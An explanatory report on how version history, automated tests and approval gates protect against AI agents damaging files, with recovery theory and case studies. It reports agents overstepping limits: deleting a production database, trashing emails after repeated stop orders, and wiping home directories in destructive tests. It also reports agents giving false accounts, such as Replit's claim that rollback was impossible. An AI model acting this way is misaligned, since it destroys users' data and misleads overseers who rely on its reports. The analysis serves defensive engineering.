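# Version control, automated tests and quality gates as safeguards for AI agents that modify their own environment

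## What these agents change, and what the three safeguards are

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a command line, in a loop until a task is done. The most widely used agents write computer code, but the same programs also organise documents, install software, run servers and answer messages. They work on real computers with the access rights of the person who started them, so their mistakes change real files. Programmers dealt with mistaken changes long before agents existed, and they rely on three safeguards. A version history stores past states so that anyone can restore them. Automated tests show when something has stopped working. Quality gates hold a change back until a program or a person has checked it. Agent developers have adopted all three. How well these safeguards protect depends on what an agent can access and which kind of failure is being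 counted.

### Model, harness and tools

A language model by itself only produces text. In its guide to Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the University of Vermont explains that the model never acts on the machine directly. It requests a tool, and the tool carries out the action. The harness is the program that runs the tools, assembles the text sent to the model and enforces permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" for the whole layer around the model. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, uses "scaffolding" for what happens before the first request and "harness" only for what happens afterwards, but the wider sense is common and causes no problems.

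*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. In each round, the harness sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a record of recent steps. The model replies with the name of one tool and an input for it, such as a file to read. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the record and starts the next round, until the model replies that it has finished or the loop reaches the round limit. Ark needed about seven tool calls per task on ten small programming tasks. A typical sequence in a commercial agent is similar. According to Anthropic, Claude Code might respond to a request to fix failing tests by running the tests, reading the errors, searching for the relevant files, reading and editing them, and running the tests again.

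The model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to rebuild the whole context every time. This matters a great deal for safety because the text in that context steers the next action, and some of it comes from files that the agent itself can edit.

### From the project folder outwards

Ark is designed to be harmless. It works on a temporary copy of the project, has five tools, and can run only one fixed test command. Agents in daily use have a shell, the program that passes typed commands to the operating system, so they can run anything the user could run, including build tools, installers, system utilities and scripts. The operating system checks the rights of the user account, but does not distinguish a command the user typed from one the harness started in the user's name. A single command can therefore empty the user's home folder, replace a library that other projects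 need, or use a password from a settings file to alter a remote database.

A harness can supervise file edits more easily than shell commands. The University of Vermont distinguishes between the built-in tools for reading and editing files, which run inside the harness, and the shell, along with every program it starts. A request to edit a file includes the file's location, so the harness can check whether it is in the project folder, but the command `python cleanup.py` doesn't list the files the script will delete. In the mode where a person approves each step, Claude Code asks before its file tools leave the starting folder, but Anthropic acknowledges in its security documentation that an approved shell command "can still write anywhere your user account can". Confining the shell requires a sandbox, a restriction that the operating system enforces.

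An agent's environment is everything it can change, including project files, settings, installed software, databases and outside services. Some users want agents to be able to change all of these. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a research group's assistants, built on the open-source program OpenClaw, that install the tools they need and fix bugs as they encounter them.

### The agent's own parts

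The environment also contains the files that determine how the agent behaves, and there are several kinds.

Settings determine which actions need approval. In Claude Code, a settings file can list commands that run without approval, so an agent that edits the file changes its own supervision. Instructions are plain text files, usually named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, with rules for a project or for the agent in general. OpenClaw loads a file of operating instructions at the start of every session, and its workspace holds another file, `SOUL.md`, for persona and tone. Memory consists of notes the agent writes for itself. Skills are saved procedures. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, an open-source agent that works with many models, saves procedures that have proved reusable and loads them into future sessions.

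Some agents can also rewrite their harness. According to Letta's *Mods* documentation, the agent Letta Code can write small programs, called mods, that its harness loads as fully trusted code. A mod can add tools, rewrite a tool's result before the model receives it, or change the policy that allows or denies tool calls.

An error in one of the agent's own parts can affect every later task, whereas an error in an ordinary project file does its damage when somebody uses that file. According to Anthropic's memory documentation, Claude Code starts each session with an empty context, then loads the instruction files and the first 200 lines (or 25 kilobytes) of the agent's index of notes. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that a project's tests need a certain database switched off, and saves that as a note. The next session begins with the note in its context but not the doubtful reasoning behind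 it. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps notes until the user or the agent removes them, so the false note can outlive the only record of how it came about. A wrong line in a project's shared `CLAUDE.md` can also affect colleagues, who receive that file with the code. The error may not recur, because the model treats notes as context rather than binding rules and may disregard any of them, good or bad.

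Mods are riskier than text that is only shown to a model, because the harness executes them. Letta's harness skips a mod that crashes, records the fault and starts anyway, and the user can also start the program without any mods. These protections help when a mod visibly fails, but they would not catch one that loads without error and approves the wrong commands.

Anthropic treats writes to many of these places as a special case. Its list of protected paths includes the folder with Claude Code's settings, the files that run whenever a terminal opens, the configuration of checks that run before a change enters the version history, and the folder that stores that history. The agent's own notes are exempt in ordinary sessions.

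### Version history

Most programmers keep their history with Git, a free version control program. Take a small web shop with a file `pricing.py`, in which one line sets the order value from which shipping is free. The developer makes a commit: Git stores the state of the project's files together with the author, the time and a short message. She then opens a branch, a separate line of commits beside the main one, and asks an agent to tidy the file there. The agent tidies it and gets the number wrong. A diff, which is a comparison of two states, shows the slip:

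```diff
-FREE_SHIPPING_FROM = 50
+FREE_SHIPPING_FROM = 500
```

If the developer notices the extra zero, she discards the branch, and the error never reaches the main line. If she overlooks it and merges the branch, she can revert the commit later. Git then adds a new commit that undoes the old one, and both stay in the history. She also pushes her commits to a remote copy on a service such as GitHub. Git normally stores the local history in a folder named `.git` inside the project, so a command that deletes the project folder also deletes the history, and the remote copy may be all that is left.

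Version history makes a change reversible if someone saved the earlier state and someone notices the need to go back. It covers only the files under version control. Claude Code's notes and Letta's mods are both stored by default in the user's home folder, outside the project, so the project's Git history would not normally contain them. Restoring files also cannot recall a message that has already been sent.

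The case for version control predates AI. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on software delivery, bases it on two requirements, reproducibility and traceability. Reproducibility means that teams can rebuild any environment automatically from stored files and get an identical result, so they can restore service in a predictable time after a hardware failure or a break-in. Traceability means that they can determine which version of every component went into an environment and compare two versions of that environment. This gives them an audit trail from each running system to the exact files it came from. A team that discovers a serious defect can also return quickly to a state it had already verified.

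All this works only if the history holds more than source code. DORA recommends also storing test scripts, deployment scripts, system settings and the libraries a program depends on, and it lists versioning only the application's code as a common mistake. Its newer advice adds prompts and agents' instruction files, and recommends a commit at every clean state because AI tools produce a lot of trial and error between good states. DORA acknowledges that a complex system can't be reproduced perfectly, because every real system has state, such as the changing contents of its databases. It also reports that thorough version control predicts continuous delivery, the ability to release changes at any time, but this is an association across organisations and does not measure how many errors a history undoes.

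### Tests and gates

The shop's developer could have caught the extra zero with an automated test, without reading the diff. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the software with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Here it might compute the shipping cost for an order of 60 and check that it is zero. This test would pass before the agent's change and fail afterwards. Programmers call such a failure, in something that worked before a change, a regression. The test reveals the error within seconds, but only because the error changes the result being checked, so a test with an order of 600 would have passed both before and after the change.

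An agent can run the tests itself, and the better ones do so constantly. Many projects also use continuous integration (CI), a service that runs tests and other checks on every proposed change on a separate machine. The separate machine matters because a program may depend on something the agent happened to install on the user's computer. Such a program fails on a clean machine, which reveals the missing dependency.

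People can ignore a failed test, but a quality gate keeps a change from taking effect until it passes a check. Some gates are automatic, as when a hosting service blocks a merge until CI succeeds. Others, called approval gates, require a person to agree. Ark uses an automatic gate followed by an approval gate. It first uses Git to check that the model's proposed edit can be applied, then displays the edit and waits for the user's consent. An automatic gate can also rely on a model. In Claude Code, a second model can review actions in place of the user and block those it classifies as risky. Anthropic has made this the default mode for interactive terminal sessions, but states that it does not guarantee safety.

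The damage a gate can prevent depends largely on when it runs. Code review and CI run after the agent has done its work and before the result reaches the main line. They can keep a bad edit out of the product, but they can't stop the agent from deleting a database while it works. Only a gate that checks commands before they run can do that, and it has to operate many times an hour.

### Errors made, errors kept and lasting harm

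Because of these differences, the phrase "the agent's error rate" is too vague to be useful. It can refer to at least three things. An error made is a wrong change by the agent, whether or not anyone catches it. An error kept is a wrong change that passes every check and stays. Lasting harm is damage that nobody can repair.

In one of Ark's ten tasks, the agent kept a faulty change that had passed all the visible tests. The task was to rename a function and update every place that used it. The agent changed the definition and the test it could see, but missed a module that still relied on the old name. The error surfaced only because Valente had prepared hidden tests, which an ordinary project does not have. Ark failed one other task, an incomplete bug fix that also passed every visible test. Ten small tasks, each run once with one model, are too few to estimate how often this happens, but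 the two failures show that an incorrect change can pass every test the agent can see.

An invented example shows how the quantities can differ. An agent makes 100 changes, and ten are wrong. Eight of the ten are ordinary bugs. One overwrites the only copy of a handwritten document, and one sends customers an email with false prices. Nobody reviews the work. The table gives the outcome with no safeguard and with each safeguard alone. The tests, when used, expose six of the bugs, which the agent repairs. The gate, when used, covers only outgoing email, and the user refuses the message.

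| Safeguard | Errors made | Errors kept | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Tests | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Version history | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Approval gate for email | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Automated tests remove most of the errors that would otherwise remain, but they don't reduce the lasting harm. Version control makes the overwritten document recoverable, but all ten errors stay until someone looks, because the version history doesn't show which changes are wrong. The quality gate stops only one error, but it is one of the two that mattered most.

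The example assumes that the first column stays at ten. In practice, an agent that sees its tests fail might make fewer mistakes later in the same task, and one that can always undo its changes might take more risks. Only measurement can show which of these happens, and a study that looks only at finished work will miss the errors the agent made and repaired along the way.

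## What rollback, tests and approval can guarantee in principle

Engineers developed the theory of recovery for databases and crash-prone computers decades before language models existed. It describes fairly exactly what each safeguard can guarantee, but it relies on assumptions that agents often break.

Rollback offers the firmest guarantee, but only for the paths the system tracks. *AgentRewind* (2026), a recovery system for long agent runs, keeps a separate Git store outside the agent's working folder and saves the folder after every step. To roll back, it compares the current files with the saved ones, deletes any the agent added, and restores any the agent changed or removed. The tracked paths then match the saved state.

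Much of what an agent depends on lies outside those paths. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) sorts this state by who controls it. A snapshot can restore an agent's private files, but a lost context can't be regenerated, because the model wrote much of it and would write something different next time. The program that coordinates several agents can revert the task list it controls at any time. Changes to databases and web services are reversible only if someone staged them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) warns that a restore can also be incomplete on the agent's own side. If the harness restores the files but keeps a note from the abandoned attempt, the agent starts again with a record of work that no longer exists.

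### The output commit problem

Suppose an agent emails an invoice to a customer, and the harness then restores a checkpoint from five minutes earlier. The agent's records no longer show the invoice, but the customer still has it. In fault-tolerant computing, this is known as the output commit problem. A system can restore its own state but can't take back what it has already released. *ACRFence* (2026), a study of checkpoints in agents, traces the limits of agent rollback to this problem.

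The classical remedy is to release an output only when the system is guaranteed never to return to a state from before it. For a machine that might crash, saving enough information to disk first provides this guarantee, since a crash loses work but doesn't make the work wrong. This isn't enough for agents, because people also roll them back after bad decisions, and saving information before sending an invoice doesn't make the invoice correct.

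That leaves the harness three options: hold the effect until a check has passed, let it happen and compensate afterwards, or require a person's approval first. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) is a layer between agents and their tools that chooses a response by the type of effect. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The bookings go through at once, so the agent receives the providers' real replies. Atomix holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

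In a test of this mechanism, Atomix released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. Every call with an outside effect has to pass through an adapter, and the result depends on a programmer correctly labelling the kind of effect there. An email wrongly labelled as reversible would be sent immediately. Holding effects also doesn't make their release all-or-nothing. If two held messages go to different services and the second fails, the first will already have been sent.

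*Cordon* (2026) collects the outside effects of a whole task and validates them together before releasing any. This could catch, for example, two payments that are each within budget but together exceed it. However, this delays the effects, and the agent has to carry on without the real reply.

Compensation avoids the delay. The idea comes from sagas, a 1987 scheme by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem for long database transactions, in which each step has a matching step that offsets it. But the original effect has still happened. The hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and other people may have acted on the booking in the meantime. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, counts a refunded double charge as an error because the customer was still charged twice. The offsetting step can also fail, and sometimes there isn't one, as with Vanlightly's example in *Remediation* of an email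 that the wrong person has already read. He adds that a permanently deleted file can't be restored without a backup, so compensation has to be prepared before the mistake.

Approval can stop an irreversible effect that no program can judge. It works only if the reviewer understands the request and the harness carries out exactly what the reviewer saw. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a system can rewrite a command between approval and execution. Tying the approval to the exact version of the command prevents this, but it doesn't help when a reviewer has seen so many prompts that he no longer reads them. Shah and Kathrotia would also keep approvals in a store the agent can't modify, because if a rollback erased them, the harness couldn't tell what someone had already authorised.

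### Requests that change when the agent repeats them

Ordinary software guards against accidental repetition with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. A payment service that receives the same key twice charges the card once and returns the original answer the second time. The method assumes that a restarted program will send the same request again, but a language model writes its request anew after a restore. It may word the payment differently or generate another key, and the service then treats the request as a new payment. In the *ACRFence* experiments, agents produced different tool calls after a restore, and duplicate detection missed the changed calls. *ACRFence* proposes logging every irreversible call and having a small model decide whether a later call repeats an old one, but the study did not test an implementation.

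The same difficulty arises without any restore whenever a request times out. The service may never have received the request, may have carried it out but had its reply lost, or may still be working on it. Li proves that no policy of checking for the effect before retrying works in general for a service without keys. If the request was lost, the agent must eventually send it again to complete the task. If the request is merely slow, but slow enough, everything the agent can read up to that moment is the same as if it had been lost, so the agent sends it again and both copies take effect.

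If the agent knows the longest possible delay, it can avoid the problem by waiting that long, allowing for any lag in the service's records, and then checking whether the request took effect. Few services publish such a limit. An idempotency key avoids the problem without the wait, provided the service honours the key and the agent reuses it when retrying.

Li also ran 25,930 trials on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of trials. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56 percent. Offering a key on every write cut the overall duplication rate from 28 to 4 percent. In every remaining case, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry. In 90 percent of the trials with a duplicate,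 the agent reported the task as complete.

Keys helped much less in *UndoBench* (2026), another benchmark with injected faults, where the share of trials with duplicates fell only from 53 to 45 percent. The size of the benefit evidently depends on the set-up, and neither benchmark measures how often such faults occur in daily use. *UndoBench* also shows that task performance is a poor guide to recovery. Agents completed 84 percent of the tasks under normal conditions but recovered in only 39 percent of the trials with faults.

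### When it is safe to restore

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact answer for a restricted setting. A fork splits a run into alternative branches, and a merge combines them again. In the paper's example, a school wants an agent to buy one laptop. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains approval for one purchase, chooses supplier R and authorises payment. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L. The restored files contain no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may request the approval again or also buy from L.

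The method relies on a record of past authorisations that the agent can't alter. Before any restore, fork or merge, the harness uses this record to list every way the task could still finish within the rules. It then removes any continuation that could, partway through, make a required result impossible to reach. The harness may safely allow all the continuations that remain. If none remain, it refuses the operation and produces a proof, which others can check, that no safe continuation exists. The check accepts every operation that the harness could carry out safely, and no others.

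Two plans can each be safe by themselves even when a workflow that must keep both available can't be. For example, a software team's normal release may require approval before deployment, while its emergency release deploys first and files a report afterwards. If the harness allows deployment first, the normal plan can no longer finish in the permitted order. If it blocks deployment, the emergency plan is impossible.

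Zheng and colleagues also prove that saving every call and authorisation isn't enough, because the record must also show which calls refer to the same action. After a restore, a request to approve purchase 42 may refer to the old approval or ask for a new one, and its wording doesn't show which. This is the same problem as the rewritten request, and the solution here is to give each action an identity that doesn't depend on the model's text.

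The proof assumes that every tool call goes through a trusted harness, that someone has written the rules formally, and that the harness has registered a finite set of possible calls before the check. Outside services must tolerate repeated requests or be able to report what they have done. Zheng and colleagues verified the core of the checker in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A coding agent with an unrestricted shell violates the first assumption, because a script it starts can contact a web service directly. In the proof, "safe" means only that the agent obeys the rules, so buying an unsuitable laptop would pass if the purchase was approved and paid for only once.

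In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions and found that the literature focuses more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it. They call rollback "the rarest capability". They say their collection is not a complete census of the literature, and it covers publications rather than products in use.

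### Intact copies of a wrong belief

A checksum can confirm that a stored file hasn't changed since it was saved, but not that its contents are true. The agent in the earlier example wrongly noted that a project's tests need a certain database switched off. Every backup may copy that note exactly, and restoring any checkpoint made after the agent wrote it will bring it back. Only an earlier checkpoint helps, so someone first has to find out when the agent wrote the note.

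Even after a rollback, the agent may repeat a mistake that was caused by its plan or instructions. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. Vanlightly argues that recovery shouldn't depend on the agent at all, because the false belief that caused the damage will also shape the attempted repair.

The value of undo therefore depends on detection. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that uses invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of picking up an error, and a run that already contains one has a 5 percent chance of failing irreversibly. With no recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the system has a 25 percent chance per step of finding and removing an existing error, about six in ten survive. The agent picks up errors at the same rate in both cases, but with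 recovery they stay in place for less time.

### What a passing test suite proves

A passing test suite proves that one version of the software passed one set of tests. It doesn't show how the software handles inputs the tests don't try, such as the shop's order of 600, or whether it meets requirements that nobody turned into a test. The result also applies only to the version tested, so if an agent edits the software between testing and release, the guarantee doesn't cover what customers receive. A gate can prevent this by releasing only the exact version that passed.

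Tests may not check what they were written to check. Mraz and colleagues describe agents working in parallel to remove an outdated option from Django, a widely used web framework. Two of them change the same test file, and after the merge one agent's test set-up displaces the other's. The affected tests then run against the wrong set-up and still pass.

Tests also check results rather than the steps the agent took. An agent could repair a function, delete an unrelated folder, and pass every test of the function. Shah and Kathrotia similarly point out that code that works correctly can come with security holes and unauthorised side effects.

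Wang and colleagues recommend tests over a second model acting as judge wherever someone can express the requirement as a program. A judge is useful for the remaining requirements, but mainly when it reads evidence that the agent didn't use. If both rely on the same outdated document, their agreement is very weak evidence that the agent is right.

### Why layers of checks can share blind spots

Teams usually combine safeguards, but estimating their combined effect from their separate success rates can be misleading. In an example with invented numbers, an agent makes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are wrong. Tests catch 60 percent of the errors, which leaves 20. A reviewer catches half of those, which leaves 10. People later find and reverse 80 percent of the remaining errors, which leaves 2. For simplicity, the example counts those 2 as lasting harm, although a team might still repair an error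 it finds very late.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is as good at spotting the errors the tests miss as at spotting any others. The chance that an error passes both checks is:

*P(both miss) = P(tests miss) × P(review misses, given that the tests missed)*

Suppose the reviewer would catch 25 of the original 50 errors, or half, if she saw them all, but the tests catch 30 errors, including 21 of those 25. She then catches only 4 of the 20 errors that reach her, or 20 percent.

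| | Review catches 50% of what tests miss | Review catches 20% of what tests miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 50 | 50 |
| Left after tests | 20 | 20 |
| Left after review (errors kept) | 10 | 16 |
| Left after later reversals (lasting harm) | 2 | 3.2 |

The 3.2 is an average over many such batches. Lasting harm rises by 60 percent, even though neither the tests nor the reviewer has a lower overall score. The true increase could be larger, because errors that escape two checks may also be harder to notice later. If people found and reversed only half of the 16, 8 would remain. Reversal can also come too late. For example, a wrong price that the team corrects on Friday may already have gone out in Thursday's emails.

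Checks also block good changes. Suppose the tests pass all 950 correct changes and the reviewer wrongly rejects 4 percent of them. Sorting out those 38 false alarms takes nine and a half hours at fifteen minutes each. The team deals with almost four false alarms per real error caught if the reviewer catches 10 errors, and more than nine if she catches only 4. A stricter reviewer might catch more errors but would probably reject more good changes too.

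Better evidence can ease this trade-off. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Luca Zanolini of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of misleading the monitors depended on a source of evidence they shared. Counting independent sources instead of the monitors' votes blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, compared with 7.4 percent for the best voting rule at the same level of safety. At those rates, counting sources would block about 9 of the 950 correct changes in the example, while voting would block about 70.

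## Reported incidents of agents damaging files and data

People have already experienced many of the failures that theory predicts and described them on bug trackers, forums and social media. Their reports are good evidence of how agents cause damage and what makes recovery possible, but not of how often damage happens.

### A study of 290 public reports

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The reports came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report bugs (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws (11). They covered 13 harnesses, mostly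 Claude Code (97), OpenAI's Codex (61), Cursor (37), Google's Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). The researchers used the findings to design YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

Of the 290 reports, 158 are incidents, meaning that somebody confirmed harm. There are also 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated effect. The collection includes complaints about too much protection, such as harnesses that keep asking for permission the user has already given.

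The researchers first read 100 of the reports and defined their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, so its labels on the first 100 could be compared with the human ones. The researchers reviewed the agent's output and refined the definitions. They do not report how often the agent and the humans agreed, so small differences between categories mean little.

The table shows what happened in the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that don't contain the relevant information, and one row adds up to 101 percent because of rounding.

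| Aspect | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Type of damage | 44% unwanted writes, 39% deletions, 17% leaked secrets |
| Harm outside the project | 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| Agent's reaction | 68% carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm, 11% gave a false account |
| User's awareness | 83% noticed at once, 10% later, 8% not at all |
| Recovery | 31% easy, 29% laborious, 40% impossible in whole or in part |

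Unwanted writes are the largest group, and they can be harder to spot than deletions because the file still exists. For example, an agent might replace a working source file with a stub or fill a file with invented data. Agents have also damaged files outside the project, which the project's Git history doesn't cover. In one report, an agent installing an add-on corrupted the harness's settings file and then deleted it. The user lost all the server configurations and access tokens stored there.

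The 40 percent in the last row is the sum of total losses (23 percent) and partial losses (17 percent). Total losses include personal files with no backup, and partial losses include work the user hadn't yet committed to Git. An easy recovery might take one Git command, while a laborious one might mean searching through old backups.

Agents caused some of these losses by running Git commands that discard uncommitted changes. Google's Gemini CLI erased eleven and a half hours of design work this way. In another report, Claude Code discarded three days of work that the user had set aside in Git, although the project's instructions prohibited the command it used. Committing at every clean state, as DORA advises, would have limited both losses.

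In a few cases, the version history disappeared too. One agent ran a delete command from the top of a project instead of its build folder and destroyed the `.git` folder, along with at least 76 unpushed commits. Another deleted much of a project and then crashed, and the checkpoints were lost in the crash. A third removed a backup copy of the Git folder while tidying up, and the user recovered the commits only from a file system snapshot taken independently of Git.

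### Causes in the model, the harness and the user

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports, including those without demonstrated harm. They found that the harness contributed to 218 incidents, the model to 168 and the user to 105. The counts total more than 290 because incidents often had several causes. For example, a model may issue the wrong command and the harness may fail to block it after the user has switched off confirmation prompts.

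The most common problem on the model's side was an action that didn't match the user's intention (130 reports). In 76 reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files that it should have archived. In 50, it went beyond the task, and in 27 it used a tool incorrectly. Unfollowed instructions were a factor in 56 reports. In 28 of these, the harness had dropped the instruction from the context when it shortened a long conversation, so a better model couldn't have followed it either. Another 21 reports involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads.

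The harness failures mostly result from the difference between built-in tools and the shell. In 77 reports, a restriction on the built-in tools didn't apply to shell commands. In 52, a filter evaluated a command by its text, although different commands can have the same effect and a single command can have many. Sandboxes contributed to the failures in 41 reports. They sometimes blocked legitimate work and couldn't protect files inside the sandbox.

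Fixed policies contributed to the incidents in 130 reports, either because they allowed too much or because they blocked so much that people turned them off. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. When users contributed to an incident, they had usually approved everything in advance or agreed to a prompt that didn't show what the command would do.

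These reports are useful mainly as a list of ways a safeguard can fail. The counts don't show that harnesses cause more damage than models, because seven in ten reports come from pages for complaints about software, where people naturally describe what the software should have prevented.

The study covers only local files, so it excludes two well-known cases from the same period, a deleted database and a deleted mailbox. Two more cases happened after the collection ended.

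### The Replit database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code for its users. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted his production database, which held live data. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database.

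The agent's claim that a rollback was impossible was false. Lemkin wrote on 18 July 2025, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. Replit's spokesman gave IT Brew the same account in *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, crediting the service's checkpoints and saying the agent had "hallucinated" that a rollback was impossible. This is the best supported of the four cases because Lemkin and Replit agree, even though he had a grievance against the company and it had a reputation to protect.

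Some press reports describe the recovery differently. Fortune (2025) wrote that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* said that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin's later post contradicts this.

No safeguard separated the agent's development work from the live database. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, but nothing in the harness enforced that instruction. Fortune reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system and developing a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

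Lemkin recovered his data from the checkpoints because he tried a rollback against the agent's advice. Had he believed the agent's false statement, he would have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Replit later made the agent search that documentation before answering.

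### The OpenClaw mailbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post on X, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The method had worked on a small trial inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to make room. The summary left out the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

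Yue's screenshot shows her using her phone to try to stop the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. She finally ran to the computer hosting the agent and ended the process.

Accounts of the damage vary widely. Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue lost her entire inbox. Çıtak (2026) put the number at over 200 emails in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) refers to hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The whole case depends on Yue's own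 account, and the post that Willison reproduces contains no number. The permanent loss may also have been smaller than reported, since email services usually keep trashed messages for a while.

Yue's harness had no approval gate. Her instruction to ask for approval was only part of the context, which the harness could shorten. A rule in the harness requiring a click for every deletion would have stayed in force after compaction. She also had no stop control that worked from her phone, because her messages reached the agent only as more text for the model, and only ending the process helped.

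The agent passed an informal test on the small inbox, but that inbox never filled the context, so the test couldn't reveal a fault that appears only when the context overflows. Testing the web shop with an order of 600 had the same weakness.

### The home directory, August 2026

Sebastien Guillemot, a developer who often runs several agents at once, was annoyed by the temporary files they left behind, so he asked Claude Fable to write a script to give each agent its own temporary folder and empty it afterwards. According to Dagens PS's *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, which draws on Guillemot's posts on X, Fable began a safety review of the script without being asked. The review twice triggered the system's safety classification, which passed the work first to Claude Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

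Opus 4.8 found that a link inside the temporary folder could lead the script to delete files elsewhere, so it wrote a guarded delete tool. It tested the tool on Guillemot's home directory, where a user's personal files and settings are stored, expecting the guard to block the deletion. The tool deleted the directory, about 700 gigabytes in all, but left the temporary files that had prompted the work.

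The accounts differ on what went wrong. In his first post, of which Campbell (2026) shares a screenshot, Guillemot wrote that the sandbox under test hadn't worked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the check flagged the directory as dangerous, but the test's cleanup step then deleted it because the code used the same variable name for the test target and the cleanup target. In either version, the agent ran a test whose failure would destroy real data. The same failure would have been harmless in a disposable user account or a virtual machine. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the change of model contributed, because Fable might have noticed the reused name, but this is speculation.

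Guillemot wrote "It's all gone" in his post of 26 August, but Tom's Hardware later reported that he had recovered most of his data from Git, from the logs of earlier agent sessions, and from Nix, a tool that can rebuild installed software from a written description. He had no daily backup. Git and Nix worked as designed, but the session logs helped only because they happened to survive on the same machine. Everything known about the case comes from Guillemot.

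### The 48,218 files, September 2026

TechRadar reported in *'I broke something'* that a developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software for analysing historical stock-option prices, and told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. The first ten repairs went well. For the last, the agent had to rebuild the test copy of the project, and it wrote its own script to delete the old one.

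The old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look normal but point to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* says the script included a guard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but the guard didn't recognise junctions. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says instead that the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them from the live project. The agent noticed the damage and reported it at once, but the deletion was already complete.

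The script also removed the parts of the `.git` folder that hold file contents and history. Git's index, which lists tracked files, survived with 7,221 entries, so the developer could still see the names of files whose contents were gone. He admitted in his post that he had not been keeping a copy on GitHub. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) notes that a local Git repository is not an independent backup.

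Regular pushes to GitHub would probably have protected only some of the files, although many commenters on Reddit concluded that pushing would have prevented the disaster. If the index covered the whole live project, Git was tracking 7,221 files, or about 15 percent of the number deleted. A remote copy would have saved those files and their history, and they may well have been the most valuable ones. The other files, perhaps market data or generated results, would have needed an ordinary backup.

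The only evidence for this case is a Reddit post, which its author has since deleted, and the logs quoted in it. It is also unclear whether he recovered anything. TechRadar treats the files as lost, while DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* notes that commenters suggested recovery software and that there is no definite information on the outcome.

Deletion through junctions is at least credible, since Zhong and colleagues had already listed a report in which Claude Code followed junctions while removing extra copies of a project and deleted the user's Windows profile folders. These accounts often involve cleanup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another agent that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

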